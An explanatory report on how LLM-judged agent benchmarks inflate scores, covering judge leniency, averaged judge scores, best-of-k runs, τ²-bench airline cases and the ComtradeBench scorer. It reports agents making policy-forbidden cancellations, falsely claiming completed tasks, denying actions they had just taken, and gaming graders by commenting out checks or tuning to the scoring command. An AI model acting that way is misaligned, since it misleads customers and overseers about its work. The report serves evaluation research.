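# How LLM-judged agent benchmarks overstate scores through polite wrong answers, averaged-out disagreement and lucky runs

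## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring how well an AI agent carries them out. The tasks resemble ordinary work, such as repairing a bug in a program, changing a customer's flight, or finding and ordering an item on a shopping site. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank agents by them. Companies also consult the scores when deciding which model to deploy, which makes benchmarks an important marketing tool, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes.

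In many of these benchmarks, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, grades the agent's work. The published score can overstate what the agent can do. The grading model may give a passing grade to a well-presented failure, averaging the grades of several models may hide disagreement between them, or the developer may publish the best of several runs. Each problem arises at a different stage between the task and the leaderboard.

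### From the task to the trajectory

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, together with the software that runs it. That software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, returns their results to the model, handles errors and submits the final answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that evaluating "an agent" measures the model and scaffold together, so two leaderboard entries can use the same model and still differ in score.

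One of the guide's invented examples is a support task in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A second language model often plays the customer in such tasks. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation within ten turns. One attempt at the task is a run.

The full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results, is the trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, give a formal version for agents that operate a web browser:

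T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

Each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning the model wrote for that action. Every action produces the next observation, and oₙ is the state of the browser when the agent stops. In the refund task, the observations would be the customer's messages and the replies from the company's systems.

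Anthropic separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. A flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked even though the airline's database contains no reservation. An evaluator that reads only the message cannot detect the error.

### The verdict on one run

An evaluator now has to decide whether the run succeeded. Reference scoring checks the run against a known correct result, such as a database state, a set of records or a suite of software tests. For the refund task, a short script can check whether the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects, runs the project's tests and passes a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

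An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read a trajectory or an output and return a verdict or a score. It usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic's rubric for the refund task has three: the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up.

Benchmarks use LLM judges mostly because scripts that check the database are slow to write and too narrow. Lù and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to find a Google Pixel phone on a classified-ads site and post an offer. A rule that looks for one particular listing will reject an agent that picked another listing just as suitable. Experts would recognise the alternative, but expert review is slow and expensive over many runs and agents. Some tasks have no correct output to compare with, since two good market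 reports on the same industry may have hardly a sentence in common. Even in coding, where tests are the usual measure, a judge can assess qualities that no executable test captures, as *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) argues. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls LLM judging a now-standard alternative to human evaluation, but adds that most judges focus on single outputs and are poorly suited to multi-step runs.

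Part of the problem is what the judge receives. Someone must decide how to turn the trajectory into a prompt, and Lù and colleagues point out that the choices vary widely, from a bare list of actions to a summary written by another language model. If the prompt includes the agent's closing message but not the booking database, that message is the judge's only evidence that a booking exists. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists this inability to check an assessment against real-world observations among the main limits of LLM judging, and covers judges that can use tools to make such checks.

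Better evidence does not guarantee a correct verdict, because a judge can overlook the decisive detail even when it is in the prompt. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses the term "argument blindness" for a judge's failure to notice that a trajectory passes wrong values to a tool. For example, an agent might call the right refund tool with the wrong order number and get a confirmation, even though the money went to someone else's account. A rubric does not guarantee a correct verdict either. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose measuring "schematic adherence", the extent to which the rubric's criteria explain the judge's overall verdict. Whatever the criteria don't explain comes from other influences, plausibly including tone and fluency.

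A polite-but-wrong answer is a run with a good tone, fluent writing or a convincing claim of success, but an incorrect result. In the refund task, the agent apologises, explains the policy and writes that the money is on its way, but never calls the refund tool. If the evaluator accepts the run, it becomes a false pass, which is a failed run counted as a success. This is the first point at which the score can rise without the agent doing better work.

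An agent can get a false pass without writing any answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a chapter-summary task in a benchmark called WildClawBench, in which the agent opened the chapter file and stopped without writing anything. The scoring software's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the software still gave it full marks.

The opposite error is a false fail, in which the benchmark rejects a run that succeeded. Reference scoring is prone to this error. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the task's designers had in mind.

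The two errors pull the score in opposite directions, and a little algebra shows which of them wins. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its runs, while the evaluator accepts a share f of the failures and rejects a share m of the successes. The measured score is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

which exceeds p only if (1 − p)f is greater than pm. Take an evaluator with f = 20% and m = 10%. An agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time scores 48%, and one that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 76%. So the same evaluator flatters the weak agent, understates the strong one and shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 28. A judge's overall accuracy therefore says little about whether a given score is too high. For that one needs the two error rates separately, and some idea of how often the agent really fails.

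### From many verdicts to one number

A task often has several criteria, which must be combined into one result. Anthropic lists three ways to do this: a weighted sum that must reach a threshold, a rule that every criterion must pass, or a mixture of the two. The choice can decide whether a run passes. Suppose the refund task has four equally weighted criteria, the three rubric items and the check that the refund went through, and a threshold of 70%. The agent that charmed the customer but issued no refund meets three criteria, scores 75% and passes. It would fail if every criterion had to pass. It would also fail if the refund check were a gate, meaning a condition that a run must meet before any other criterion earns credit.

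The verdicts then go through further averages. Write v(t, r, j) for the verdict of judge j on run r of task t, as a number between 0 and 1. With N tasks, R runs of each task and J judges, a typical benchmark score is

S = (1 / NRJ) · Σₜ Σᵣ Σⱼ v(t, r, j)

and the leaderboard prints S. Every sum in the formula discards something. The sum over tasks can bury a weakness: if only a few tasks cover some kind of work, failure on all of them barely moves the total. The other two sums matter more here.

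Combining the judges' scores is the second step that can raise the final score. Benchmark designers use several judges so that one model's quirks don't decide the result. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), for instance, averages the scores of three judges on tasks that have no single correct answer. But a run scored 6, 6 and 6 out of 10 has the same mean as one scored 9, 8 and 1, so both pass if the pass mark is 6. The judges agree that the first run is mediocre, while the judge that gave the second run a 1 may have caught a fatal flaw that the other two missed.

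In this report, mean anchoring is taking the average of several judges' scores as the verdict, which makes a split between judges look like agreement on a middling score. The term is not established, and "anchoring" already has other meanings in research on LLM judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) use it for the influence of an earlier score included in a judge's prompt. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses it for a judge's reliance on the answer it is supposed to assess. Both are biases within a single judge, whereas mean anchoring comes from averaging the scores and would remain even if every judge had scored independently.

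Averaging the judges' scores inflates the result only when the low score was the right one. If the judge that gave 1 was mistaken, the average understates the agent's performance. This problem is older than LLM judges. *Calibration with confidence* (2015), which deals with panels that assess grant proposals and job applications, criticizes simple averaging for ignoring differences between assessors. Using one judge instead of three does not solve this, because *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) notes that a single judge can "collapse disagreement and hide uncertainty", since there is no second score to compare with the first.

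The third point concerns the runs. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, and Anthropic warns that a task an agent passed in one evaluation may defeat it in the following one. A score from a single pass through the benchmark therefore lands somewhat above or below the agent's own average. A lucky run is one that scored above that average by chance and that the developer reports as the agent's score. If the developer made several runs and published the best, the excess is predictable. For K attempts that differ only by noise with standard deviation σ, the best will on average exceed the mean by

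E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses this expression for developers who submit K variants of a model and report only the highest scorer, and it fits repeated runs of one agent equally well. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent with an even chance on each has a σ of 5 points. The expected maximum of five standard normal draws is about 1.16, so the best of five runs will come out near 56% for an agent whose true rate is 50%.

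That calculation doesn't involve a judge, so lucky runs inflate scores from test suites and database checks just as they inflate judged ones. Some benchmarks label results from repeated runs as pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) or pass^k (the chance that all k succeed), which tells readers what the number means. A best-of-five result is misleading when it looks like an ordinary score.

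### Manipulation, optimisation and chance

An inflated score does not prove that anyone cheated, because optimisation and chance can also inflate scores. Deliberate manipulation means knowingly raising the score without improving the work, as when a developer runs an agent twenty times, discards nineteen results and presents the remaining one as typical. Optimisation can have the same effect without anyone realising. A team that adjusts its prompts and keeps whatever scores higher will also keep changes that raise the judge's rating without improving the work, and so will a training process that rewards the judge's approval. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* finds this effect even without training, when a system generates several answers and keeps the one that the judge rates best. Chance can inflate a score whenever results are noisy and only one is published.

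Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets hold of the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough online, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by commenting out checks that its code would fail. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Neither definition requires a motive to deceive, which is sensible for testing models because their motives are hard to establish, but neither addresses what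 the people who published the score knew.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes an agent asked to write one robust program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The scoring software played 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent and let the program keep its memory between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds, tallied which one won and stayed with it. It had tuned this program to the exact command that ran the scoring. This may be optimisation without intent on the developers' part, but the agent's behaviour looks much more purposeful.

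All three causes can act through the same flaw, and the leaderboard would show the same figure each time. The summary task, for example, gave full marks for an empty submission. An agent that breaks off early by accident gets a higher score. A team that tunes its agent on that score may drift towards early stopping without ever learning why the numbers improved. A developer who has read the scoring code can submit blanks on purpose.

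Luck, optimisation and manipulation call for different remedies and leave different evidence. Gains from luck tend to disappear when someone runs the agent again. Gains from optimisation persist when the same evaluator scores a second run, but shrink when a different evaluator, ideally one with a reference answer, scores the same trajectories. Manipulation can look like either in the data, and identifying it usually requires a record of how many runs the developer made and what happened to the unreported ones.

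## Customer-service agents that are courteous and take the wrong action

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im (2026) scored this episode three ways in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Reference scoring failed it because the reservation database ended in the wrong state. An LLM judge read the conversation and passed it. A short rule that uses no language model classed it as a "premature commitment", meaning that the agent made a forbidden write (a change to the database that the policy did not allow).

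The airline is part of τ²-bench, the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task by finding a loophole. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe an airline database with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that write to it.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, reproduces the policy's cancellation rule. The agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the flight is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The booking software doesn't enforce this rule, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document warns of this twice. A forbidden cancellation therefore goes through just as a permitted one does, and the customer gets what they asked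 for.

### What each evaluator could see

Im used all 50 airline tasks and 40 tasks from the benchmark's online shop. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, served as agents under four conditions. The first had no safeguards. The second checked the evidence before each write, the third also let the agent correct a rejected write, and the fourth also forced a stop if the correction failed. Im ran every combination of task, model and condition three times, for a total of 90 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 episodes, each a complete conversation.

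Four evaluators scored every episode, each with different information:

- Reference scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct answer stored for the task.
- The LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini again, received the customer's instructions, the messages and the log of tool calls. It had neither the correct answer nor the policy.
- The policy-aware judge was the same model with the same material plus the full policy document.
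- The two-fact check compared whether the task called for a write with whether a write took place.

Some judges get much less information. In the customer-support experiment of *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, so it could not detect the 200 of the 300 planted faults that left the reply unchanged. Im's judge also had the tool log, but the software shortened long tool results and removed the middle of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters.

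To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the benchmark's answers. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each episode: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to write or not was correct. Im chose the 120 to cover the different patterns of disagreement between evaluators, then weighted the labels to estimate the results for all 2,160 episodes.

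These labels have weaknesses. The annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. They agreed on how the request was handled in 84% of episodes and on the write in 75%, but on policy compliance in only 65%. After a meeting, they decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so that an agent could correct its own missteps, and relabelled that question. Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement expected by chance, stayed at about 0.31 because both were now answering "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining disputes, which affected 62 of the 120 episodes, through discussion. When Im recalculated the results using only labels they had agreed on independently, the main findings on task handling and writes held. The ranking on policy compliance changed, and Im draws no conclusion from it.

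### A judge that passes almost everything

Reference scoring failed 1,007 of the 2,160 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of those, or 92.3%. The judge failed only 17 episodes that reference scoring passed. The two methods agreed on 56.2% of episodes. These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, while reference scoring passed about 53%.

The human labels support the lower figure. Reference scoring matched the annotators' judgment of whether the agent had handled the request correctly on an estimated 81.8% of episodes, compared with 58.4% for the judge. Passing every episode would have matched them on 56.8%.

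The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. The annotators' labels put the true failures at about 43% of episodes, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures. An evaluator with those error rates can hardly tell a good agent from a bad one. In the earlier formula for the measured score, they correspond to f ≈ 0.92 and m ≈ 0.03, so an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time would score about 94%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 96%.

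Reference scoring made mistakes too, but more of them were false fails (11.2% of episodes) than false passes (7.0%). Cao describes how a false fail can arise. A customer complained about a delayed flight, and the task's stored answer was a $150 voucher. The policy lets the agent offer a voucher "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 took this to mean that it had to change the flights first, so it changed them and then issued a $150 voucher. The run scored zero because the stored answer did not include a flight change.

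Eleven of the 120 labelled episodes contained a forbidden write. Reference scoring failed all 11, but the judge passed them all. Im then repeated the test with complete transcripts, in case the trimming had removed the evidence, and the judge still passed 10 of the 11.

Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline episodes, compared with 2 of 240 in the shop. Im suggests that this difference arises because few of the shop's tasks require a refusal. Cao's audit of the two domains points to another reason, that the shop's software enforces more of its own rules. For example, once an agent has modified an order, the order's status changes and the tools reject further modifications.

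The safeguards in Im's experiment did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, and they sometimes blocked legitimate ones. One shop customer wanted to change a pending order, which the policy allows. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950. It rejected the change five times, and the episode ended with the order unchanged. The judge passed this episode too, so it was lenient toward polite agents that failed to act as well as those that did the wrong thing.

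### Why a stable judge can be wrong

The judge scored each episode twice and returned the same verdict on 98.2% of them. A judge that passes nearly every episode will have high agreement between runs even if its verdicts are unreliable. Two judges that each passed 95% of episodes at random would agree about 90% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.90.

Test designers distinguish between reliability, which means getting the same result under the same conditions, and validity, which means measuring what the test is supposed to measure. Repeating a judgement tests only its reliability. It exposes errors that vary between calls, such as when a borderline case passes once and fails once. If a judge wrongly passes a task because the customer was satisfied, it will probably do so on both calls and on most further calls.

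Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same combination in a test of 21 judge models, although their judges compared pairs of answers rather than agent runs. They showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge would choose the first-placed answer about half the time. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, repeated their verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95 but strongly favored one position. Qwen's preference was 19 percentage points, so one position won about 69% of the comparisons. Norman and colleagues point out that always choosing the first answer would give a judge perfect reliability.

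A high repeat rate therefore does not justify trusting a judge's scores. Someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with an independent standard.

### Two facts about a write

Im's two-fact check makes no judgement about the conversation. It takes one fact from the benchmark, which is whether the stored answer for the task includes a write. It takes the other from the tool log, where a write counts only if the tool returned no error. Together they give four outcomes:

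| | The agent wrote | The agent did not write |
|---|---|---|
| **The task expects a write** | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
| **The task expects no write** | Premature commitment (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

The check caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this follows almost entirely from the definition. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if the annotators called the write decision wrong and the agent had made a write that the task did not expect. Any such episode automatically falls in the "premature commitment" cell.

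The check's performance on the other episodes is better evidence. It agreed with the annotators about whether the agent had handled the request correctly on an estimated 76.6% of episodes, well above the judge's 58.4% and not significantly below reference scoring. The check caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators thought the write decision was wrong. These were the 11 forbidden writes and 13 cases in which the agent failed to make a necessary write. The check also marked as failures 6 of the 67 episodes in which the annotators thought the decision was right.

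Most of the failures the check missed were on tasks that called for a write. An agent that cancels the wrong reservation still passes because it has made a write. Such errors help explain why the check itself falsely passed 21.6% of episodes. The check also credits an agent that does nothing with a correct refusal on every task that calls for no write.

The check needs someone to record, for each task, whether a write is expected. This is far less work than specifying the whole final database, and Im suggests that companies could do it once for each type of request. That would not work for cancellations, because whether the agent should cancel depends on the booking date, the ticket class, the insurance and the customer's reason, so two requests of the same type can need opposite answers. If the company marked every cancellation request as expecting a write, the forbidden cancellation on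 τ²-bench would pass the check. Marking each case individually means applying the policy to it, which is the judgement the agent got wrong.

Even a yes-or-no annotation can be disputed. In the voucher task, the stored answer originally required a write. The benchmark's maintainers later decided that the agent should not issue a voucher, because the customer did not want to change or cancel the flight. An agent that sends the voucher would pass the two-fact check under the old answer but fail under the new one. According to Cao, the maintainers changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks between June 2025 and March 2026, including all seven that Cao had identified as ambiguous.

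### Why the policy document did not fix the judge

The first judge may have passed the forbidden cancellation because its input showed the customer's request and the agent's cancellation but included no document stating that the airline prohibited it. Im tested that explanation with the policy-aware judge, which still passed all 11 forbidden writes. Overall agreement with the annotators on task handling rose only from 58.4% to 62.2%.

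The judge in the main experiment was also a small model, so Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes with two stronger judges. The results below are for complete transcripts. "Fully correct" episodes are the 55 that the annotators approved on all three questions.

| Evaluator | Agreement with humans on task handling | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
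|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Reference scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, was clearly better than GPT-4.1 mini when neither had the policy. False passes and false fails each made up about 13% of its episodes. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes, but 11 is too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 23% to 83%, even assuming the episodes are independent). With the policy, Sol passed no forbidden writes but rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. The policy made it stricter but no better at distinguishing correct episodes from incorrect ones.

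Even with a written policy, the judge has to check whether the facts meet its conditions. In the cancellation that Im traced, the conversation never established any of the conditions for cancelling. A transcript like this can look fine because the error is a missing step. To catch it, the judge has to find the rule, list the facts it requires and notice that they are absent. A judge can also accept the agent's word for those facts. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an airline agent's actions against the policy before they take effect. The model approved a payment because the agent stated that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

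Models can err in the opposite direction by applying rules too literally. Another version of the *PolicyGuard* checker required a formal offer of insurance, with costs and benefits, after the customer had already declined insurance. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a judge rejected runs because the agent had sent a message and called a tool in the same turn, even though the judge acknowledged that the agent had done what the customer asked. Im does not establish why Sol became so strict, but such literalism could be part of the reason. If so, some of the 40 rejections may rest on real breaches of procedure. The annotators had decided to overlook missteps that the agent corrected before the end, but the policy document gave Sol no such instruction.

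Some policies also don't determine a single right answer. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic-economy flights but lets any customer change ticket class. It does not specify whether a customer who upgrades from basic economy may then change flights. Cao found that in one task, GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 treated the upgrade as a way around the restriction, while Kimi K2 Thinking applied the restriction anyway. The maintainers later resolved two tasks that depend on this question by having one customer request the upgrade and the other refuse it. The policy stayed the same, so it is as ambiguous for a judge as for the agent.

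When judging policy compliance directly, none of Im's four evaluators did better than a rule that called every episode compliant. That rule agreed with the annotators on 68.8% of episodes, while the evaluators agreed with them on 59.5% to 67.2%. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so the result may reflect the difficulty of the question as much as the weakness of the evaluators.

### False success

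The agent truthfully told the customer that it had cancelled the reservation. In other failures, the agent reports something that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the system contradicts it.

Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench trajectories from the benchmark's public leaderboard, covering eight model families. Under reference scoring, 1,730 had failed. A program searched the agent's final message in each failed run for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions such as "I cannot". It classified 616 as false success, 753 as honest failure and the rest as ambiguous. False success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in a telecom domain where the simulated customer operates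 the phone and can see whether it works. Advani suggests that the customer's ability to check may discourage false claims, but one domain with 15 cases is too little evidence to establish this.

A human check of 200 of these labels confirmed 91.5% of them. But the labels are broader than the definition, because the program looked for a failed run and confident wording without checking whether the specific claim was false. An agent that made a forbidden cancellation and truthfully reported it would also be labeled a false success.

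Five LLM judges then assessed about 295 of the trajectories. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence c between 0 and 1. Advani converted the answer into a suspicion score s, equal to 1 − c if the judge thought the task complete and to c if it did not. The measure of success was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a randomly chosen false success F and a randomly chosen genuine success G, it is

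AUROC = P(s_F > s_G) + ½ · P(s_F = s_G)

or the chance that the judge is more suspicious of the false success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The measure suits a judge that passes too much, because it ignores where the judge draws the line between pass and fail. If a lenient judge were at least less confident about the failures, its AUROC would be high, and a stricter pass mark would solve the problem.

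The best combination of judge and prompt, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640. Given the full task specification, including the expected actions, the same model scored 0.632. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious would catch only 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size.

The highest score came from a prompt that left out the agent's final message. Removing the message raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 and improved three of the other four judges, while DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. With about 100 runs in each group, the standard error of each AUROC is around 0.04, so the individual changes are weak evidence. Taken at face value, they suggest that the final message misleads judges but that most of the problem remains without it.

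A rewriting test isolates the message's effect better. Advani took 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the final message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. The new wording alone led GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, to each change their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission, or about a quarter.

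Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable in other settings too. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow long workplace handbooks, reports that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), banking agents broke conduct rules in 287 episodes. In 26.1% of those episodes, two LLM judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken an action it had just taken. In a typical case, an agent processed a withdrawal from a credit agreement after the deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed. The customer's scripted follow-up question was worded as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials.

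Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. These agents report success or failure by writing to a database, so there was no closing message to influence the judges, which saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. According to Advani, the judges took long and complex sequences as a sign of completion, even when the calls only read information and could not have placed an order or sent a payment. An explicit warning that read-only calls cannot complete such tasks raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.394 to 0.537, while Sonnet's results worsened as it received more information.

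The AppWorld figures are harder to interpret than those from τ²-bench. For AppWorld, Advani compared false successes with honest failures, so every run had failed. A judge that correctly and confidently rejected all of them would have an AUROC of 0.5. The scores therefore show that the judges could not tell which failed agents had claimed success, but not how many failures the judges passed. Advani also did not vary sequence length while holding everything else constant, so the explanation based on length is less certain than the effect of the rewritten messages.

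As an alternative to judges, Advani trained simple classifiers on word frequencies in the τ²-bench transcripts. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. Flagging 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. AUROC fell to about 0.69 when a classifier trained on airline runs was tested on shop runs, or the reverse. A company could use such a tool to decide which conversations to review, but it is too inaccurate to score a benchmark. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Im's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that newer judges would do better.

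### Giving the judge a smaller job

Some newer benchmarks limit what an LLM judge can decide. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, includes 50 τ²-bench airline cases and keeps their original scoring. An agent passes a case only if the database exactly matches the correct final state and the agent told the customer every required fact. An LLM judge also assesses policy compliance, but its verdict does not affect the score. Courtesy therefore cannot raise the score, but an agent can skip a required check without penalty if it still reaches the right final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tries to close this gap by also auditing the procedure.

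*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, still uses a judge in scoring but gives it a checklist for each task. The judge receives a record of what the agent did and, for each item, must return a verdict, the supporting evidence and the relevant event in the record. A separate rule-based check also contributes to the result. With the checklist, the judge does not have to work out which parts of a long policy apply, but someone has to write a checklist for every task. One failed item, however minor, fails the judge's part of the assessment. The judge in the benchmark's baseline tests is GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that rejected 40 of 55 correct episodes when Im gave it a policy to apply.

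## ComtradeBench and the scorer that never checked the data

Ordinary programs, like LLM judges, can reward good presentation over correct results. ComtradeBench, which tests whether agents can collect data from an unreliable online service, scores them with a program that contains no language model. That program gives 98.7 points out of 100 to both a correct set of records and a made-up one.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this flaw in a benchmark that some of them had built and that won second place in a public competition. They had finalized the scoring program and published a leaderboard before they suspected a problem, so nobody planted the flaw as a demonstration.

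### What the rubric rewarded

ComtradeBench gives the agent a query and a limited number of requests. The agent has to download every page of a table from a simulated service, remove duplicate records, drop the rows that contain only totals, and submit the cleaned records with a description of the file and a log of its work. The records look like international trade statistics, but the tasks require no economics. The difficulty comes from the service, which may send records twice, reject requests that come too quickly, return server errors or change a page's contents between requests. A random seed determines the records and the faults, so the benchmark can easily regenerate the correct answer for any run.

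The original scorer never used that answer. It awarded points on six criteria, some with misleading names. "Correctness" compared the number of records in the file with the number the agent reported submitting. "Robustness" rewarded the agent for logging a retry, whether or not the retry recovered any data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer with three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 records. All three had the same tidy log, and each gave an accurate count of its own records. The invented records had the right format and plausible values, but none of their identifiers appeared in the real data.

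| Criterion | Maximum | Empty file | Invented records | Correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Completeness | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Robustness | 15 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Efficiency | 15 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Data quality | 15 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Observability (the log) | 10 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **64.8** | **98.7** | **98.7** |

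They also ran the reverse test on a smaller task with 25 records, where a correct submission scored 98.0 and an empty one 64.5. Attaching a contradictory report to the correct records lowered the score by 39.8 points, to about 58, so an agent with perfect data and a contradictory report would rank below an agent with no data and a tidy report.

An LLM judge makes a similar mistake when it accepts an agent's closing message as proof of a booking. The cause is easier to find in ComtradeBench because anyone can read the scoring program. None of the six criteria requires the records to be true, so a language model or human expert who applied the same rubric faithfully would also have passed the invented records. The program always gives the same output the same score, which makes it another evaluator with high reliability and low validity.

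The scorer's results even confirmed a hypothesis that the data did not support. Zhang and colleagues had registered a prediction that steadily worsening faults would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Under the original scorer, GPT-5 lost 1.1 points when the faults worsened, enough to confirm the prediction under the rules they had set in advance. But the records it submitted were equally accurate in both conditions. The difference came entirely from parts of the score that do not depend on the data.

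### The scaffold made the decisions

A better scorer alone would not have fixed the leaderboard, because the systems were nearly level on every task except one. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B got exactly the same score for every seed. There was some spread in the overall averages, with GPT-5 at 93.2 and Llama at 89.3.

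The scaffold explains the ties. It repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and totals, moved from page to page and submitted the file. The model only filled slots in a template, such as which query to run. The faults were supposed to test the very decisions that the scaffold was making. Zhang and colleagues express the requirement that ComtradeBench failed as

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

where D_claimed is the set of decisions the benchmark claims to test and D_model is the set it leaves to the model. If a claimed decision is missing from D_model, developers can either hand it to the model or present the score as a measurement of model and scaffold together.

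The repaired benchmark leaves all these decisions to the model and compares the submitted records with the correct ones. Let S be the submitted records, G the correct set, and U the distinct correct records that appear in S. Precision P is |U|/|S|, the share of the submission that is right. Recall R is |U|/|G|, the share of the correct records that the agent found. The score is their harmonic mean, known as F₁:

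F₁ = 2PR / (P + R) = 2|U| / (|S| + |G|)

Duplicates and totals increase S but not U, so they lower the score. On a task where page contents changed between requests, GPT-5 usually submitted 24 of the 36 records and nothing else, for a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F₁ of 0.80. An empty or entirely made-up file scores 0.

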